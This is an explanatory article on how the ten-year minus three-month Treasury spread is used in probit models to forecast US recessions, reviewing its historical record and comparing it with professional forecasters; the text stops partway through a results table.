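# The Treasury Yield Spread as a Recession Predictor and Its Record in Real-Time Studies

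## What the spread is and how it becomes a recession probability

The Treasury yield spread is the difference between the interest rates the US government pays on long-term and short-term debt. The long-term rate is usually higher, but the short-term rate rose above it before every US recession from 1969 to 2020. Since the late 1980s, economists have used this reversal to forecast recessions about a year ahead, often with a model whose only input is the spread. The spread reversed again by a wide margin in late 2022, but no recession followed, and economists have since debated how to interpret the failed prediction.

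### Yields, the yield curve and inversion

The US Treasury borrows by selling securities that mature in anywhere from a few weeks to thirty years. The yield on a security is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding it to maturity, so the yield rises when the price falls. The yield curve plots yields against maturities on a given day and normally slopes upward.

From here on, "the spread" means the ten-year Treasury yield minus the three-month Treasury bill yield, in percentage points. If the ten-year yield is 4.5 percent and the bill yield is 3.7 percent, the spread is 0.8. An inversion is a period when the spread is below zero.

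Other pairs of maturities would also work, and the reasons for choosing this one are mostly practical. In *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*, a 2006 guide for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Estrella and Trubin preferred Treasury securities because consistent data go back to the 1950s and the yields include no significant premium for default risk. Two maturities that are far apart forecast the economy best, and ten years is the longest with a long, consistent record. For the short maturity, some researchers use the federal funds rate, which is an overnight rate. The resulting spread has been very accurate in some periods and less so in others. Estrella (2005), in an earlier set of questions and answers also titled *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*, objected that the Federal Reserve controls this rate too directly for it to reflect what investors expect.

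Market analysts often watch the ten-year minus two-year spread, which turns negative earlier and more often than the ten-year minus three-month spread. Estrella and Trubin calculated that when the two-year version is zero, the three-month version is still about 0.21 percentage points on average, so a headline about an inverted curve may refer to a day when the three-month version was positive.

Estrella and Trubin also recommended monthly averages over daily values. Between 1968 and 2005, the spread was negative on 100 days in months when its average was not. Dealers quote bills at a discount rate based on a 360-day year, which Estrella and Trubin make comparable with a bond yield using the formula 365d / (360 − 91d), where d is the quoted rate as a decimal. A quoted 5 percent becomes 5.13 percent, enough to turn a small positive spread negative.

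What moves the spread is easier to see once it is split into parts:

spread = average short-term rate expected over ten years − current short-term rate + term premium

Someone with money to lend for ten years can buy a ten-year note or forty three-month bills in succession. If investors cared only about the expected return, the ten-year yield would equal the average short rate they expected over the decade. This is the expectations hypothesis. Its pure form has failed repeated statistical tests, as Estrella noted, because a long-term security, unlike a bill, carries the risk that its price will drop if rates rise before it matures. The term premium is the part of the long yield that compensates investors for this risk. Nobody can observe the premium, so Rosenberg and Maurer (2008), in *Signal or Noise?*, estimated it with a statistical model and treated the rest of the spread as expectations.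 They warned that such measurements are imprecise.

Suppose the bill yields 5 percent and investors expect short rates to average 3.5 percent over the next ten years. With a term premium of 0.5 percentage points, the ten-year yield is 4.0 percent and the spread is −1.0. With a premium of 2.0, the ten-year yield is 5.5 percent and the spread is +0.5, even though investors expect the same fall in rates. Rosenberg and Maurer described the premium as a buffer that normally keeps small changes in expectations from inverting the curve. When the premium is small, a modest expected fall in rates is enough to invert it.

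The spread is linked to recessions mainly through the first two terms. When the Federal Reserve raises short-term rates to bring down inflation, investors expect it to lower them again later, so long-term rates rise by less. The tightening both slows the economy and flattens the curve. An inversion therefore usually means that investors expect lower short-term rates, and central banks often cut rates because the economy is weak. They can also cut because inflation has subsided while the economy keeps growing, which is one reason to treat the signal as a probability.

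### What counts as a recession

Most of the research uses recession dates from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation whose Business Cycle Dating Committee keeps the standard chronology of US peaks and troughs. The government doesn't publish one. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee looks for a decline that is deep, widespread and longer than a few months, but an extreme result on one criterion can make up for a weaker result on another, which is how the two-month downturn of 2020 qualified. The committee consults monthly figures on income, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights. A recession starts in the month after the peak and includes the month of the trough, so the 2020 recession, with its peak in February and trough in April, covers March and April.

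The committee waits until it has no doubt before announcing a peak or trough. Since 1978, when it took its present form, it has announced six peaks, each four to twelve months after it occurred. Troughs have taken eight to 21 months. Two of the six recessions, those of 1990–91 and 2020, were already over when the committee announced that they had begun. It announced the December 2007 peak on 1 December 2008, so anyone fitting a model in the autumn of 2008 had no official confirmation that the economy had been shrinking for most of a year. The committee has never revised an announced date, so researchers have a fixed target afterwards.

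A second definition counts any single quarter in which real GDP, meaning output adjusted for inflation, falls. Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, called this an R1 recession quarter and used it to compare a model on equal terms with the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). Every quarter since late 1968, a panel of economists in the SPF has estimated how likely real GDP is to fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. The survey question is about these single-quarter declines and doesn't mention the NBER.

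The R1 rule's match with the NBER's dates is fair. Using the GDP figures published about three months after each quarter ends, Rudebusch and Williams found that the rule identified 14 of the 21 NBER recession quarters in their sample. It also flagged five quarters that the NBER counts as expansion, one of them (early 1978) only narrowly. The rule that newspapers favour, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, did slightly worse. It identified only ten of the 21 and missed the recessions of 1980 and 2001 entirely, though it flagged just two expansion quarters.

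An R1 forecast and an NBER forecast can therefore both be sound and still disagree. GDP can shrink for a quarter during an expansion or grow for a quarter during an NBER recession. GDP figures also change after they are first published. Statisticians issue an advance estimate about a month after the quarter, then a fuller one, then revisions for years afterwards, so a quarter first reported as negative can later turn positive. Rudebusch and Williams scored forecasts against the figure published about three months after the quarter, reasoning that later revisions include changes of method that no forecaster could have known about.

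### The probit model

A probit model converts a number of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. The standard one for recessions is

P = Φ(a + b × spread)

where P is the probability that the month twelve months from now will be an NBER recession month. The function Φ(z) gives the share of a standard bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation one, that lies to the left of z. To find a and b, researchers code each past month as 1 if it fell in a recession and 0 if it did not, and pair it with the spread twelve months earlier. They then choose the two constants under which the observed string of ones and zeros would have been most probable.

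The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes the best-known version of the model and updates it through the year. *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) gives a constant, a, of −0.5333 and a coefficient on the spread, b, of −0.6330, both fitted to data from January 1959 to December 2009. The spread averaged 0.7822 percentage points in July 2026. Multiplying it by b gives −0.4951, and adding a gives −1.0284. About 15.2 percent of the area under a standard normal curve lies to the left of that point, so the model's probability of recession in July 2027 is 15.2 percent. In April 2026, the spread was 0.626 percentage points and the probability for April 2027 was 17.6 percent.

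| Spread | a + b × spread | Probability of recession in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | −1.80 | 4% |
| 1.00 | −1.17 | 12% |
| 0.78 (July 2026) | −1.03 | 15% |
| 0.00 | −0.53 | 30% |
| −0.84 | 0.00 | 50% |
| −1.70 | 0.54 | 71% |

The spread has widened a little since July. The St. Louis Fed's *10-Year Treasury Constant Maturity Minus 3-Month Treasury Constant Maturity* shows 0.80 percentage points for August 2026 and 0.90 for September. That series uses a slightly different three-month rate, and its July figure was 0.05 points below the New York Fed's. Adjusting for that difference, the same formula gives a recession probability of about 13 percent for September 2027.

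The recession probability changes smoothly as the spread crosses zero. A spread of +0.1 gives 27.5 percent and a spread of −0.1 gives 31.9 percent, although only the second counts as an inversion. The probability exceeds 50 percent only when the spread falls below −0.84. Estrella noted that economists have theoretical reasons to expect a low spread to precede weak growth, but none that tie recessions to zero in particular. Inversion is a rule of thumb drawn from the historical record. A forecaster who wants a yes-or-no prediction has to pick a cut-off probability. A cut-off of 30 percent gives nearly the same predictions as the inversion rule, while a cut-off of 50 percent would exclude many shallow inversions.

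The same fall in the spread raises the recession probability more at some levels than at others. A fall from 3.0 to 2.5 raises it by about one percentage point, while a fall from 0.5 to zero raises it by ten. This is why Estrella and Trubin advised readers to watch the level of the spread and pay little attention to its latest change.

The probability refers to a single month, a year away. The chance that a recession will begin at some point during the year is a different quantity and needs a differently fitted model. Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov estimated that chance at about 51 percent as of April 2025 in *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025). Their figure is not comparable with the New York Fed's monthly reading.

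The constants also depend on the years used to fit them. Estrella and Trubin's version, fitted to data through 2005, had a = −0.6045 and b = −0.7374. For the July 2026 spread, that older formula gives 12 percent instead of 15. The difference is small here, but it comes from adding only four years of data, which included one recession.

### Forecasts made in real time

A real-time forecast uses only the data and estimates available on its date, even if a researcher reconstructs it later. Market yields suit this test because they are known at once and never revised. The constants that convert the spread into a probability are harder to handle because they can be re-estimated with later data. In July 2006 the spread averaged 0.01, and Estrella and Trubin's formula gave a real-time forecast of a 27 percent probability of recession in July 2007. The New York Fed's present constants give 29 percent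 for the same spread, but that is not a real-time forecast, because whoever estimated them already knew about the recession that began at the end of 2007.

The distinction affects how to read any long chart of past recession probabilities. The New York Fed's chart uses constants fitted to data through 2009, so its values before 2010 depend partly on the recessions they appear to predict. Its values for the 2020s are a fairer test because the constants were fitted without data from that decade.

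### Scoring the forecasts

The simplest benchmark for a recession model is the base rate, the share of all months or quarters that are in recession. NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* gives an average of 10.3 months of recession and 64.2 months of expansion per cycle between 1945 and 2020, so the base rate is about 14 percent (10.3/74.5). A model based on interest rates is useful only if it forecasts better than a constant 14 percent. Compared with this base rate, the July 2026 reading of 15.2 percent is hardly a signal in either direction.

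Comparing forecasters requires a score. In a hypothetical example of five quarters, only the last is a recession, so the base rate is 20 percent. A model gives recession probabilities of 10, 40, 10, 20 and 30 percent, in order. A second forecaster always gives the base rate, and a third, who believes recessions no longer happen, always gives 1 percent.

| Score | Model | Always 20% | Always 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
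| Mean absolute error | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Brier score | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Log score | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Mean absolute error is the average gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 0 or 1. The model's gaps are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.30. Lower is better, so the forecaster who dismisses recessions scores best, which is a defect of the measure. If the true chance of recession is q and the forecast is p, the expected error is q + p(1 − 2q), so forecasting zero minimizes it whenever q is below one half. This matters a good deal because recessions are rare.

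The Brier score squares each gap before averaging. The model's score is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49) / 5, or 0.14. Squaring gives the one large miss more weight, and the third forecaster drops to last place. The root mean squared error is the square root of the Brier score, or 0.38 for the model, so it ranks forecasters in the same order.

The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In the final quarter, the model's recession probability was 30 percent, so its score is 1.20. The third forecaster gave 1 percent, for a score of 4.61. A forecaster who had said zero would have an infinite score. As with the Brier score, lower is better and a forecaster does best on average by reporting an honest probability, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. One such mistake can decide a comparison in a sample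 with few recessions.

AUC ("area under the curve") depends only on the order of the forecast probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen recession period received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen expansion period. The model's 30 percent forecast for the recession quarter is higher than three of its four forecasts for the other quarters and lower than the fourth, which is 40 percent, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every forecast would not change the AUC, so a model can have an excellent AUC and still give probabilities that are far too low or too high.

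### Three positions on the record

Some economists hold that the spread remains a good predictor. Crump and Gospodinov, writing well after the inversion of 2022, still called its record since the 1950s "unparalleled", and a model's estimate of a 71 percent chance of recession leaves a 29 percent chance that none occurs. Others think the signal has weakened. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, fitted a probit model using the spread and the short-term rate. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well the model fits actual recessions, fell from 0.30 to 0.25 when recent years were added to the sample. A third view is that models combining the spread with other data now predict recessions better than the spread alone. Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara, in the abstract quoted in Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), reported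 that the missing recession is no longer a puzzle when the model includes the debt service ratio, the share of private income spent on interest and debt repayments.

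## The case that the spread predicts recessions

The case for the spread rests on a run of correct signals and on statistical tests in which it beat more than two dozen other indicators. Economists can accept both kinds of evidence and still disagree about why the spread predicts recessions.

### From interest-rate cycles to recession forecasts

Economists described the pattern long before they used it to forecast. Haubrich (2020), in *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?*, credits Reuben Kessel with one of the earliest clear statements. Kessel reported in 1965 that the yield curve flattened as an expansion aged and sloped downward only around business-cycle peaks. Writers in the business press differed on what an inversion predicted. One took it as a sign of growth in 1957, and another took it as a sign of recession in 1987. Even the early forecasts are hard to evaluate. Haubrich quotes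 Larry Butler of the San Francisco Fed, writing about the inverted curve in December 1978, as saying that the market seemed to expect a mild recession from mid-1979. Estrella, in his 2005 questions and answers, instead credits Butler with correctly predicting that 1979 would have no recession.

Modern work began with Campbell Harvey's 1988 paper on consumption, which Haubrich describes in detail. Harvey started from a theory of saving, in which people who expect hard times buy bonds that will pay out when those times come. The theory led to an equation:

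consumption growth = β₀ + β₁ × real spread + β₂ × real short rate

"Real" means after subtracting expected inflation, which Harvey had to estimate. He used bonds that matured in a year or less because the theory ties each maturity to growth over the same period. In data from 1959 to 1987, the spread had no significant predictive power one quarter ahead. It did best after 1972, when it explained 28 percent of the variation in consumption growth two quarters ahead and 31 percent three quarters ahead. Past stock returns and past consumption growth explained between 2 and 6 percent.

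A year later, Harvey (1989), in *Forecasts of Economic Growth from the Bond and Stock Markets*, used the spread between ten-year and three-month yields to predict growth in gross national product (GNP), then the usual measure of output. The spread explained 32 percent of the variation in the following year's growth between 1953 and 1989, while the latest quarterly return on the S&P 500 share index explained less than 5 percent. Harvey also made 54 forecasts for 1976–89, re-estimating the equation each quarter using only earlier data. In that test, the spread's R² was about 0.35, while the R² for stocks was negative, meaning that they predicted growth less accurately than a simple average would have. The spread's root mean squared error was no larger than that of any of seven established forecasting groups, although Harvey had fitted the equation to revised data that those groups never had.

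Harvey ended with a forecast of growth between the third quarters of 1989 and 1990. In the second quarter of 1989 the ten-year yield was about 0.21 percentage points below the bill yield, so the equation gave 0.019 + 1.117 × (−0.002084), or growth of 1.7 percent. Harvey expected a slowdown without a contraction, but an NBER recession began in August 1990, near the end of the forecast period. A forecast of annual growth can be fairly accurate and still miss a turning point, which is a good reason to predict recessions directly.

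James Stock and Mark Watson also included the slope of the yield curve in 1989 as one of seven series in a new index of leading indicators. Later accounts differ on which spread they used. Haubrich describes it as the ten-year yield minus the six-month yield, while Estrella and Mishkin, whose tests appear below, describe it as the ten-year minus the one-year.

In *The Term Structure as a Predictor of Real Economic Activity*, Estrella and Hardouvelis (1991) used quarterly averages of the ten-year minus three-month spread to predict real GNP growth at horizons from one to 20 quarters. According to Haubrich, the spread helped to predict total growth over periods as long as 16 quarters, with an R² between 0.13 and 0.38, but it helped to predict growth in a single quarter only up to about seven quarters ahead. A spread of −1.29 implied that output would be shrinking two and three quarters later.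 The spread also predicted consumption and investment, but not government spending, which is less tied to the business cycle.

Estrella and Hardouvelis then fitted a probit model that predicted NBER recessions from the spread four quarters earlier. The spread still predicted both output and recessions when they added the index of leading indicators and past output growth, and it still predicted growth when they added short-term interest rates. They also found that it predicted better than a survey of forecasters.

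### A contest among 27 indicators

Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin ran the most thorough of the early tests in *Predicting U.S. Recessions* (1998). They collected 27 quarterly series for 1959–95, including interest rates, share prices, measures of the money supply and three leading indexes. They fitted a separate probit model to each series at every horizon from one to eight quarters, then refitted each model with the spread added.

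In-sample results show how well a model fits the same years used to estimate it. For the out-of-sample results, Estrella and Mishkin estimated each model with data up to a given quarter, made one forecast, added a quarter and started again. The forecasts covered 1971 to early 1995. They scored each model with a pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (ln Lᵤ / ln L꜀)^(−(2/n) ln L꜀)

Here Lᵤ is the probability of the observed sequence of recession and expansion quarters under the model, L꜀ is the same probability under a model with only a constant, and n is the number of quarters. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means a fit no better than that of the constant-only model. Out of sample, the value can be negative, which means the constant-only model fit better. The table gives the in-sample figure first and the out-of-sample figure second.

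| Predictor | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 6 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.15 / 0.14 |
| New York Stock Exchange index | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.00 / −0.02 |
| Commerce Department leading index | 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.13 / −0.33 | 0.02 / −0.04 | 0.00 / −0.01 |
| Stock and Watson's 1989 index | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
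| Spread and stock index together | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.16 / 0.12 |

The spread is among the weaker indicators one quarter ahead, but almost no other indicator does as well at four quarters. Its four-quarter score hardly changes between the two tests, while the leading indexes' scores fall sharply. Its predictive power weakens after six quarters, and its out-of-sample scores at seven and eight quarters are negative.

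Adding other variables to the spread usually improved the in-sample fit but made the out-of-sample forecasts worse. The worst case was a broad measure of the money supply, adjusted for inflation. At three quarters ahead, adding it raised the in-sample pseudo-R² from 0.27 to 0.31 but lowered the out-of-sample pseudo-R² from 0.33 to −19.75. A few very confident mistakes can produce a value this low because the pseudo-R² uses the same logarithms as the log score. Only share prices improved the forecasts with any consistency beyond one quarter, and even they made the four-quarter forecasts slightly worse.

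Estrella and Mishkin also tried replacing the spread with a variable that recorded only whether the curve had inverted. It predicted recessions less accurately, and it added no predictive power once the spread was in the model. The depth of an inversion therefore provides information beyond the fact that the curve has inverted.

These were not real-time forecasts, because Estrella and Mishkin used the latest revised version of every series and assumed that a forecaster knew at once whether the current quarter was in recession. Knowing the current quarter's status helped all the models, but the revised data probably helped the spread's rivals most, since yields aren't revised. Stock and Watson's index had a further advantage because they designed it in 1989, when they already knew about most of the recessions in the test. The spread still outperformed its rivals, even though the test somewhat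 favoured them.

The recession of 1990–91 was the hardest case. Estrella and Mishkin (1996), in *The yield curve as a predictor of recessions in the United States and Europe*, reported that the spread model, a year ahead, gave a 25 percent probability of recession in the fourth quarter of 1990. That seems low, but the model usually gave less than 10 percent during expansions. Based on a spread of −2.18 in early 1981, the model's final version gave a probability of 86.5 percent for early 1982, when the economy was in recession. Estrella and Mishkin suggested that tight monetary policy had played a smaller part in 1990 and that the spread had been moving within a narrower range.

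Stock and Watson's index missed the 1990 recession entirely. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1992) argued that the financial series in the index had misled them because monetary policy was not especially tight before that recession. They examined 45 indicators and found that almost all had failed in 1990, and that the few that succeeded had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. Estrella and Mishkin instead faulted the index for having too many components, because in their tests the spread alone gave some warning. Their evidence is better on this point because they tested the spread separately. But a forecaster in 1989 would have needed to know which of the 45 indicators to trust.

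European data offer a partial check on whether the American result was luck. Estrella and Mishkin fitted the same kind of model to Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy for 1974–94. During recessions, the German model gave even higher recession probabilities than the American one, and the British results were fairly good. The French and Italian models raised more false alarms, which Estrella and Mishkin attributed partly to uncertainty about when those countries had been in recession.

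### The record, inversion by inversion

The table below lists the inversions from 1966 to 2019, with NBER's recession dates. The inversion dates for 1969 to 1981 come from Harvey, who gave only the year, so most of the leads are ranges. An inversion that began late in one year may appear under the next, so some of the early leads could be a few months longer. "−0.12 or lower" reflects Estrella's finding that the monthly average spread fell to that level or lower before every recession between 1960 and 2005.

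| Inversion | Depth (percentage points) | First month of recession | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | below zero | none | none |
| 1969 | −0.12 or lower | January 1970 | up to about 12 months |
| 1973 | −0.12 or lower | December 1973 | up to 11 months |
| 1979 | −0.12 or lower | February 1980 | up to about 13 months |
| 1981 | −2.18 (first-quarter average) | August 1981 | at least 5 months |
| 1989 | −0.21 (second quarter) | August 1990 | 14 to 16 months |
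| 2000 | −0.12 or lower | April 2001 | 4 to 15 months |
| 2006 | below zero | January 2008 | 13 to 17 months |
| 2019 | below zero | March 2020 | 3 to 14 months |

Phillips (2026), in the Axios article *Why the Treasury yield curve is in focus again*, gives the usual summary that the spread predicted eight recessions in a row from 1969 to 2020 without a false positive. The table supports this count, but it also shows that a count starting three years earlier has eight correct predictions out of nine.

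Estrella's questions and answers report a single false signal since 1950 in one answer and none since 1960 in another, though both periods include the 1966 inversion, which no recession followed. In Haubrich's chart, which starts in 1953, the spread falls before every recession but drops below zero before most of them, not all. Estrella and Mishkin noted that the spread's signals were much weaker in the 1950s, even though the recessions of that decade were not mild. The theory gives no reason to start the record in 1969, when the first inversion after 1966 occurred.

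Defenders of the spread can reasonably point out that the economy weakened around the time of the 1966 inversion. Credit became scarce, growth slowed, and industrial production fell markedly in 1967. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in their 1982 history of monetary trends, even treated 1966 as the start of a recession. But the test is whether an NBER recession followed, and none did. Anyone who counts 1967 as a success because the economy weakened must also count the slowdowns that no inversion preceded as misses. Eight correct signals out of nine is the fairer figure for 1966 to 2020, and it is still impressive.

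The count also depends on how researchers average and quote the yields. In Haubrich's chart, the spread comes close to inverting before the 1990 recession but does not invert. The chart uses quarterly averages, which smooth out brief dips, and does not convert the bill rate from its discount basis. The conversion formula given earlier turns a quoted bill rate of 8 percent, roughly the level in mid-1989, into a bond-equivalent yield of 8.28 percent. Without this conversion, the spread is 0.28 percentage points higher, so a spread of −0.21 would appear as +0.07.

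Two episodes in the 1990s came close to being false alarms. The monthly spread fell to 0.42 percentage points in one and 0.12 in the other, then recovered, and the economy kept growing. The shallowest inversion that Estrella counted before a recession was −0.12, so the spread separated signals from non-signals perfectly, but by only 0.24 percentage points. A difference of that size changes the New York Fed's recession probability by only about five percentage points.

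The curve inverted in 2019 and a recession followed in 2020, within the usual lead time, but a pandemic caused it. Bond investors in the summer of 2019 could not have been pricing in a virus that nobody had identified. They may have been right that the economy was weakening for other reasons, and a recession might have come anyway, but there is no way to check. The episode counts as a success under the NBER rule, just as 1966 counts as a failure, but it adds little to the evidence that the spread detects approaching recessions. Without it, the record from 1969 is seven out of seven.

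### Why ten years and three months

Estrella and Mishkin tested the one-year and ten-year yields as the long rate, and the federal funds, three-month and six-month rates as the short rate. The ten-year minus three-month spread forecast best out of sample, although the others gave similar results. Estrella explained that this pair became standard because it was reasonably accurate over a long period. He considered the exact choice a minor refinement, since most spreads move together.

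Choi, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Yield Spread Selection in Predicting Recession Probabilities*, tested that view by using an algorithm to select the yields. They fitted a logistic regression, a close relative of the probit, to nine Treasury yields, with maturities from three months to twenty years, and the NBER recession dates from June 1961 to 1995. The regression included a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which drives the weights of less useful predictors to exactly zero. They increased the penalty until only two yields remained, then tested the resulting model on data from 1996 to July 2020.

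At every horizon, the algorithm selected one longer and one shorter yield and gave them opposite signs, which produced a form of spread even though it had not been instructed to look for one. For forecasts twelve months ahead, it selected the seven-year and three-month yields, with weights of 1.039 and −1.231. These unequal weights fitted the years before 1996 better than the standard spread did but forecast the later years worse, with an average log score of 0.277 against 0.258 for the standard spread. Choi and colleagues attributed this to estimation error, because the extra weight had partly fitted chance features of the earlier period.

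| Twelve-month forecasts, 1996–2020 | Log score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year and three-month, estimated weights | 0.277 | 0.850 |
| Seven-year minus three-month | 0.250 | 0.861 |
| Ten-year and three-month, estimated weights | 0.284 | 0.836 |
| Ten-year minus three-month | 0.258 | 0.846 |

The simple seven-year minus three-month spread did slightly better than the standard one. Choi and colleagues judged the gain insignificant because the ratio of the two models' predictive likelihoods was only 1.008, far below the conventional threshold of about 3.2. That comparison is too strict because their ratio is a monthly average, whereas the threshold applies to a whole sample. Compounded over 295 months, 1.008 becomes roughly ten. But those months contain just three recessions, and neighbouring months are hardly separate tests. Another pair of maturities might therefore be a little better,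 but there are too few recessions to prove it.

In the test period, the standard spread was almost no better than guessing at forecasting recessions three months ahead, with an AUC of 0.52. The AUC rose to 0.65 at six months and 0.85 at twelve. When Choi and colleagues extended the training period to 2015, the twelve-month AUC in the remaining years was a perfect 1.00, but those years included only one recession, in 2020.

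The evidence is less favourable for the popular alternative, the ten-year minus two-year spread. Choi and colleagues included the two-year yield among the nine they supplied to their algorithm, which did not select it at any of the eight horizons. Phillips also describes the three-month version as the more accurate predictor. Estrella suspected that traders prefer the two-year note because it is easy to buy and sell, which has no bearing on forecasting. The choice of spread can matter. In September 2026, the two-year version narrowed to about 0.20 percentage points and prompted talk of an approaching inversion, while the three-month version was widening towards 1.0. According to Phillips, the two-year yield had risen because investors expected higher policy rates over the next couple of years.

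### The appeal of a single number

Much of the spread's appeal is practical, since yields are known at once and never revised. Estrella and Mishkin had to allow a delay of two months for the Commerce Department's index and three for GDP. The Commerce Department also revised its index to improve its record, so its past performance looks better than it did to people using it at the time. In 1996 the Conference Board, which had taken over the index, added a Treasury spread to it. The Board at first used the monthly change in the spread, although researchers had found that the level predicted recessions, and it did not announce a correction until 2005.

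The probit model is also simple. It needs one estimated slope and a constant, whereas the Commerce index combined 11 series and Stock and Watson's used several past values of each of seven series. A model with fewer estimates is less prone to fitting coincidences. Estrella and Mishkin reduced theirs to a short table that anyone could use with the yields in a newspaper. In that table, a spread of 0.76 percentage points meant a 10 percent chance of recession in four quarters, and −0.82 meant 50 percent. The New York Fed's present formula gives a 50 percent probability at almost the same spread, but a 10 percent probability at about 1.18.

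Estrella and Mishkin proposed the spread as a quick check on larger models and expert judgement, not a replacement for them. If the spread disagreed with a more elaborate forecast, the forecaster should review the assumptions behind that forecast. They also argued that nobody had constructed the spread by fitting it to past recessions, as the makers of leading indexes had done. This is true of the weights, which are just plus one and minus one, but less true of the maturities, because Estrella and Mishkin compared several pairs and then reported the best pair's success over the same decades. The algorithm did not find a clearly better pair, which suggests that this choice made the record look only slightly better than it should.

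## The real-time test against professional forecasters

Professional forecasters are a harder test for the spread than another statistic, because they can consider the spread along with everything else. Rudebusch and Williams made this comparison using almost four decades of forecasts, and gave their model only the data available to forecasters at the time. They started from two bodies of research that seemed to conflict, one showing that economists predict recessions badly and the other that the yield curve predicts them well. If both were right, forecasters had been neglecting publicly available information.

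### The survey question

The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Documentation* (2021), the American Statistical Association and the NBER started the survey, and the bank took it over in 1990. Each panelist gives the probability of a fall in real GDP (real GNP before 1992) for the current quarter and each of the next four. Rudebusch and Williams used the panel's average answer, and the median panel size was about 34. For a few early surveys that lacked a four-quarter-ahead forecast, they substituted the three-quarter-ahead figure from the same survey. Their main results also held when they dropped those years.

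The survey asks for the probability of a decline in GDP, not the probability of a recession, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* page points out, although the answers are often called recession probabilities. The best-known figure is the "anxious index", the probability that GDP will decline in the next quarter. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index* page gives the example of February 2001, when the index was 32 percent, shortly before the peak that the NBER later dated to March. But that 32 percent referred to the second quarter of 2001, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent, according to the figures published about three months after the quarter ended. The forecasters were right to worry about a recession, but by those figures GDP did not decline in the quarter they were asked about.

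Rudebusch and Williams therefore scored all the forecasts on R1 recession quarters, which match the NBER's dates only roughly. The R1 rule missed seven NBER recession quarters, mostly because output rose briefly during a recession, as it did in mid-1970 and mid-1982. It counts only the third quarter of 2001 as part of that year's recession. The rule also flagged five expansion quarters, three of them within two quarters of an NBER recession and the other two in early 1978 and spring 1979. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence of which forecasts would have predicted NBER recessions better.

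### The model's forecasts

The model was a probit with the spread as its only input:

P(R1 recession quarter in t) = Φ(α + β × spread in quarter t − h − 1)

Here h is the forecast horizon in quarters, from zero for the current quarter to four. Rudebusch and Williams fitted a separate equation for each horizon and re-estimated all five every quarter, using only data from 1955 up to the latest quarter then available. The estimates of α and β changed little after the mid-1980s, and forecasts made after 1988 would have been almost as accurate without further updates to them.

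The subscript t − h − 1 means that the model used the previous quarter's average spread. In the May 2006 survey, for example, the four-quarter-ahead forecast was for the second quarter of 2007. The model used the average spread for January to March 2006, five quarters before the target, so other researchers would call this a five-quarter horizon. The panelists had more recent information. The Philadelphia Fed sends out the questionnaire after the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, and the panelists reply around the middle of the quarter's second month, usually after a new employment report has come out. They could also see that week's bond yields. The Philadelphia Fed believes that the surveys before 1990 had similar timing but has no records to confirm this.

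The model still has the advantage of hindsight, because a forecaster in 1970 had no particular reason to choose this spread or this equation, which Estrella and Hardouvelis published in 1991. Rudebusch and Williams therefore also reported results from 1988 onwards, when the early research was already circulating.

They scored the forecasts mainly against the three-month GDP figure, which they called "first-final" and the government now calls the third estimate. They also repeated the comparison with the advance estimate, the first that forecasters and their clients see. They didn't know which kinds of error the panelists most wanted to avoid, so they used the mean absolute error, the root mean squared error and the log score. Fitting a probit model minimizes the log score, so the other two measures put the model at a slight disadvantage.

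To judge whether a difference in accuracy could be luck, they used a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. For each quarter, it takes the difference between the two penalties:

dₜ = penalty for the SPF forecast − penalty for the spread forecast

If the two are equally accurate, d should average zero over time. The test divides the actual average by its standard error and checks whether the result is too large to be due to chance. But neighbouring quarters are not independent. A panel that fails to foresee a recession in one survey will usually fail in the next too, so 154 quarters contain much less information than 154 independent trials. Rudebusch and Williams used a standard error that allows for this dependence and works comparatively well in small samples.

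### The results by horizon

The table gives the root mean squared error first and the log score second, using the first-final data. Lower is better for both. A dagger marks a spread forecast that was significantly more accurate than the SPF forecast at the 5 percent level.

| Quarters ahead | SPF, 1968–2007 | Spread, 1968–2007 | SPF, 1988–2007 | Spread, 1988–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.261 / 0.239 | 0.313 / 0.350 | 0.193 / 0.160 | 0.251 / 0.241 |
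| 1 | 0.291 / 0.290 | 0.296 / 0.291 | 0.196 / 0.181 | 0.238 / 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.313 / 0.334 | 0.303 / 0.332 | 0.214 / 0.210 | 0.222 / 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.330 / 0.372 | 0.307† / 0.319† | 0.244 / 0.250 | 0.218 / 0.187† |
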